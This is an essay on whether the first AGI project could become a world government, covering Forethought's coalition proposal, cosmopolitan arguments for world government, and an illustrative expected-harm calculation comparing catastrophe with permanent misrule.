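Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers which checks to build into the first project to develop AGI, in case the project turns into a world government. This could happen without anyone planning it, because the project's board would decide which rules its AI followed, and a large enough intelligence explosion would then give the board power over everyone else. If the project belonged to a private company, the chief executive might become a dictator. Forethought thinks this possibility of world government makes it more desirable for a coalition of democratic governments to run the project, so that if one member became authoritarian, the others could resist.

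Each government would have a fixed share of the votes, with larger shares for larger countries. Forethought wants fixed shares because AGI might allow a country to increase its population very quickly, by creating digital citizens or by raising children with artificial wombs and robots. Under one person, one vote, the fastest-growing country could take over. The arrangement would also be temporary, with members agreeing in advance to renegotiate it after some years, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did.

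This plan leaves out most of humanity. Forethought argues that including everyone would make less difference than it seems, because going from one ruler to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. This is a reason to fear dictatorship more than a limited franchise. But a project that represented 800 million people would still exclude 90 per cent of the world, which is a large loss if each person's exclusion counts equally.

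Forethought also worries that a global electorate might choose an authoritarian government. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents approved of rule by a strong leader or the armed forces. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31 per cent, which is still too high to treat democracy there as secure.

The promise to renegotiate might be the weakest safeguard. Intelsat's members could leave or build rival satellites, so each had some power to insist on new terms. But a coalition with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to change the terms. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favours an international project but lists concentration of power among the main reasons for hesitation.

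### The cosmopolitan case

Some philosophers support a world government for reasons other than safety. Cosmopolitans hold that every person matters equally, whatever their nationality. In *The controversial case for a world government*, Koenig-Archibugi defends a political union of humanity and argues that it need not lead to global tyranny.

Cabrera argued in *Political Theory of Global Justice* (2004) that a world of sovereign states is biased against the poor. Governments answer to their own citizens, so they have little reason to share wealth with foreigners who cannot vote for them. He wants to bind states into democratic institutions with authority over them, partly modeled on the European Union.

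A world of sovereign states also lets some people endanger others without their consent. The roughly four-fifths of humanity living outside the United States and China have no vote on whether either country races to build superintelligence, though they would share the consequences of a disaster. A world parliament would give them a say. This would be fairer than the present arrangement, though it would not guarantee a careful decision.

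The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Global Democracy* (2008), called for a directly elected world parliament to deal with war, injustice and damage to the environment. In his later book *From Despotism to Democracy* (2023), he allows that a global despotism might have to come first to deal with climate change, and that democracy could follow. The plan depends on the despot giving up power, or on people being able to take it back. Both have happened in individual countries, as when Spain became a democracy after Franco died. But Spain had democratic neighbours, and its dictator died. A world despotism with advanced AI might have no democratic neighbours and a ruler who never dies.

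Most liberal philosophers reject world government, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they generally want international institutions with enough authority to limit states' sovereignty significantly. John Rawls, who rejected a world state for Kant's reasons, also wrote of the present order's "extreme injustices, crippling poverty, and inequalities".

### Misrule against catastrophe

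*The Time of Perils* (2025) argues that a world system of governance would significantly reduce the risk of human extinction. *Singleton*, a post on LessWrong, agrees that a single world government would reduce most such risks, but adds that a stable tyranny would itself be one of them. Whether reducing the other risks is worth risking tyranny depends on how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be.

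Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 20 per cent without a dominant authority and 8 per cent with one, but that the authority adds a 15 per cent chance of permanent misrule. If a catastrophe counts as 100 units of harm, the expected harm is 20 units without the authority. With it, the expected harm is 8 units plus 15 per cent of the harm from misrule. The authority is the better choice if misrule is half as bad as a catastrophe (15.5 units in total) and the worse choice if misrule is nine-tenths as bad (21.5 units). The two options are equal if misrule is four-fifths as bad.

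The table shows the expected harm with the authority for other values. Any figure below 20 favours the authority.

| Added chance of permanent misrule | Misrule half as bad as catastrophe | Nine-tenths as bad | One and a half times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.5 | 12.5 | 15.5 |
| 15% | 15.5 | 21.5 | 30.5 |
| 25% | 20.5 | 30.5 | 45.5 |

With the probabilities in the original example, the choice depends on how bad misrule would be. The severity of misrule matters less if its probability is very different. At 5 per cent, the authority is the better choice in every column, and at 25 per cent it is the worse choice in every column. The 25 per cent row matches Caplan's figure for a world with one country, but his estimate covers a much longer period than anyone could plan for, so it would need adjusting before it could be used here.

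How bad misrule would be compared with catastrophe depends partly on what "catastrophe" means. If it means devastation in Bostrom's sense, which most people might survive, the survivors could rebuild, perhaps within a few centuries. Permanent misrule would probably be much worse than that, and the authority in the example would not be worth the risk. If catastrophe means extinction, misrule looks less bad by comparison, since people would still be alive and some might have lives worth living. Caplan notes that about 75 per cent of Cambodians survived three years of the Khmer Rouge, but he also wonders whether an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction, a question that evidence about weapons or governments could not settle.

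The calculation also leaves out the danger of creating the authority. If the attempt added a 3 per cent chance of a war as bad as the catastrophe, the authority would be preferable only if misrule were less than 0.6 times as bad as the catastrophe. Good safeguards would strengthen the case for the authority. With no added risk of war, a constitution that halved the chance of misrule to 7.5 per cent would make the authority preferable unless misrule were more than 1.6 times as bad as the catastrophe.
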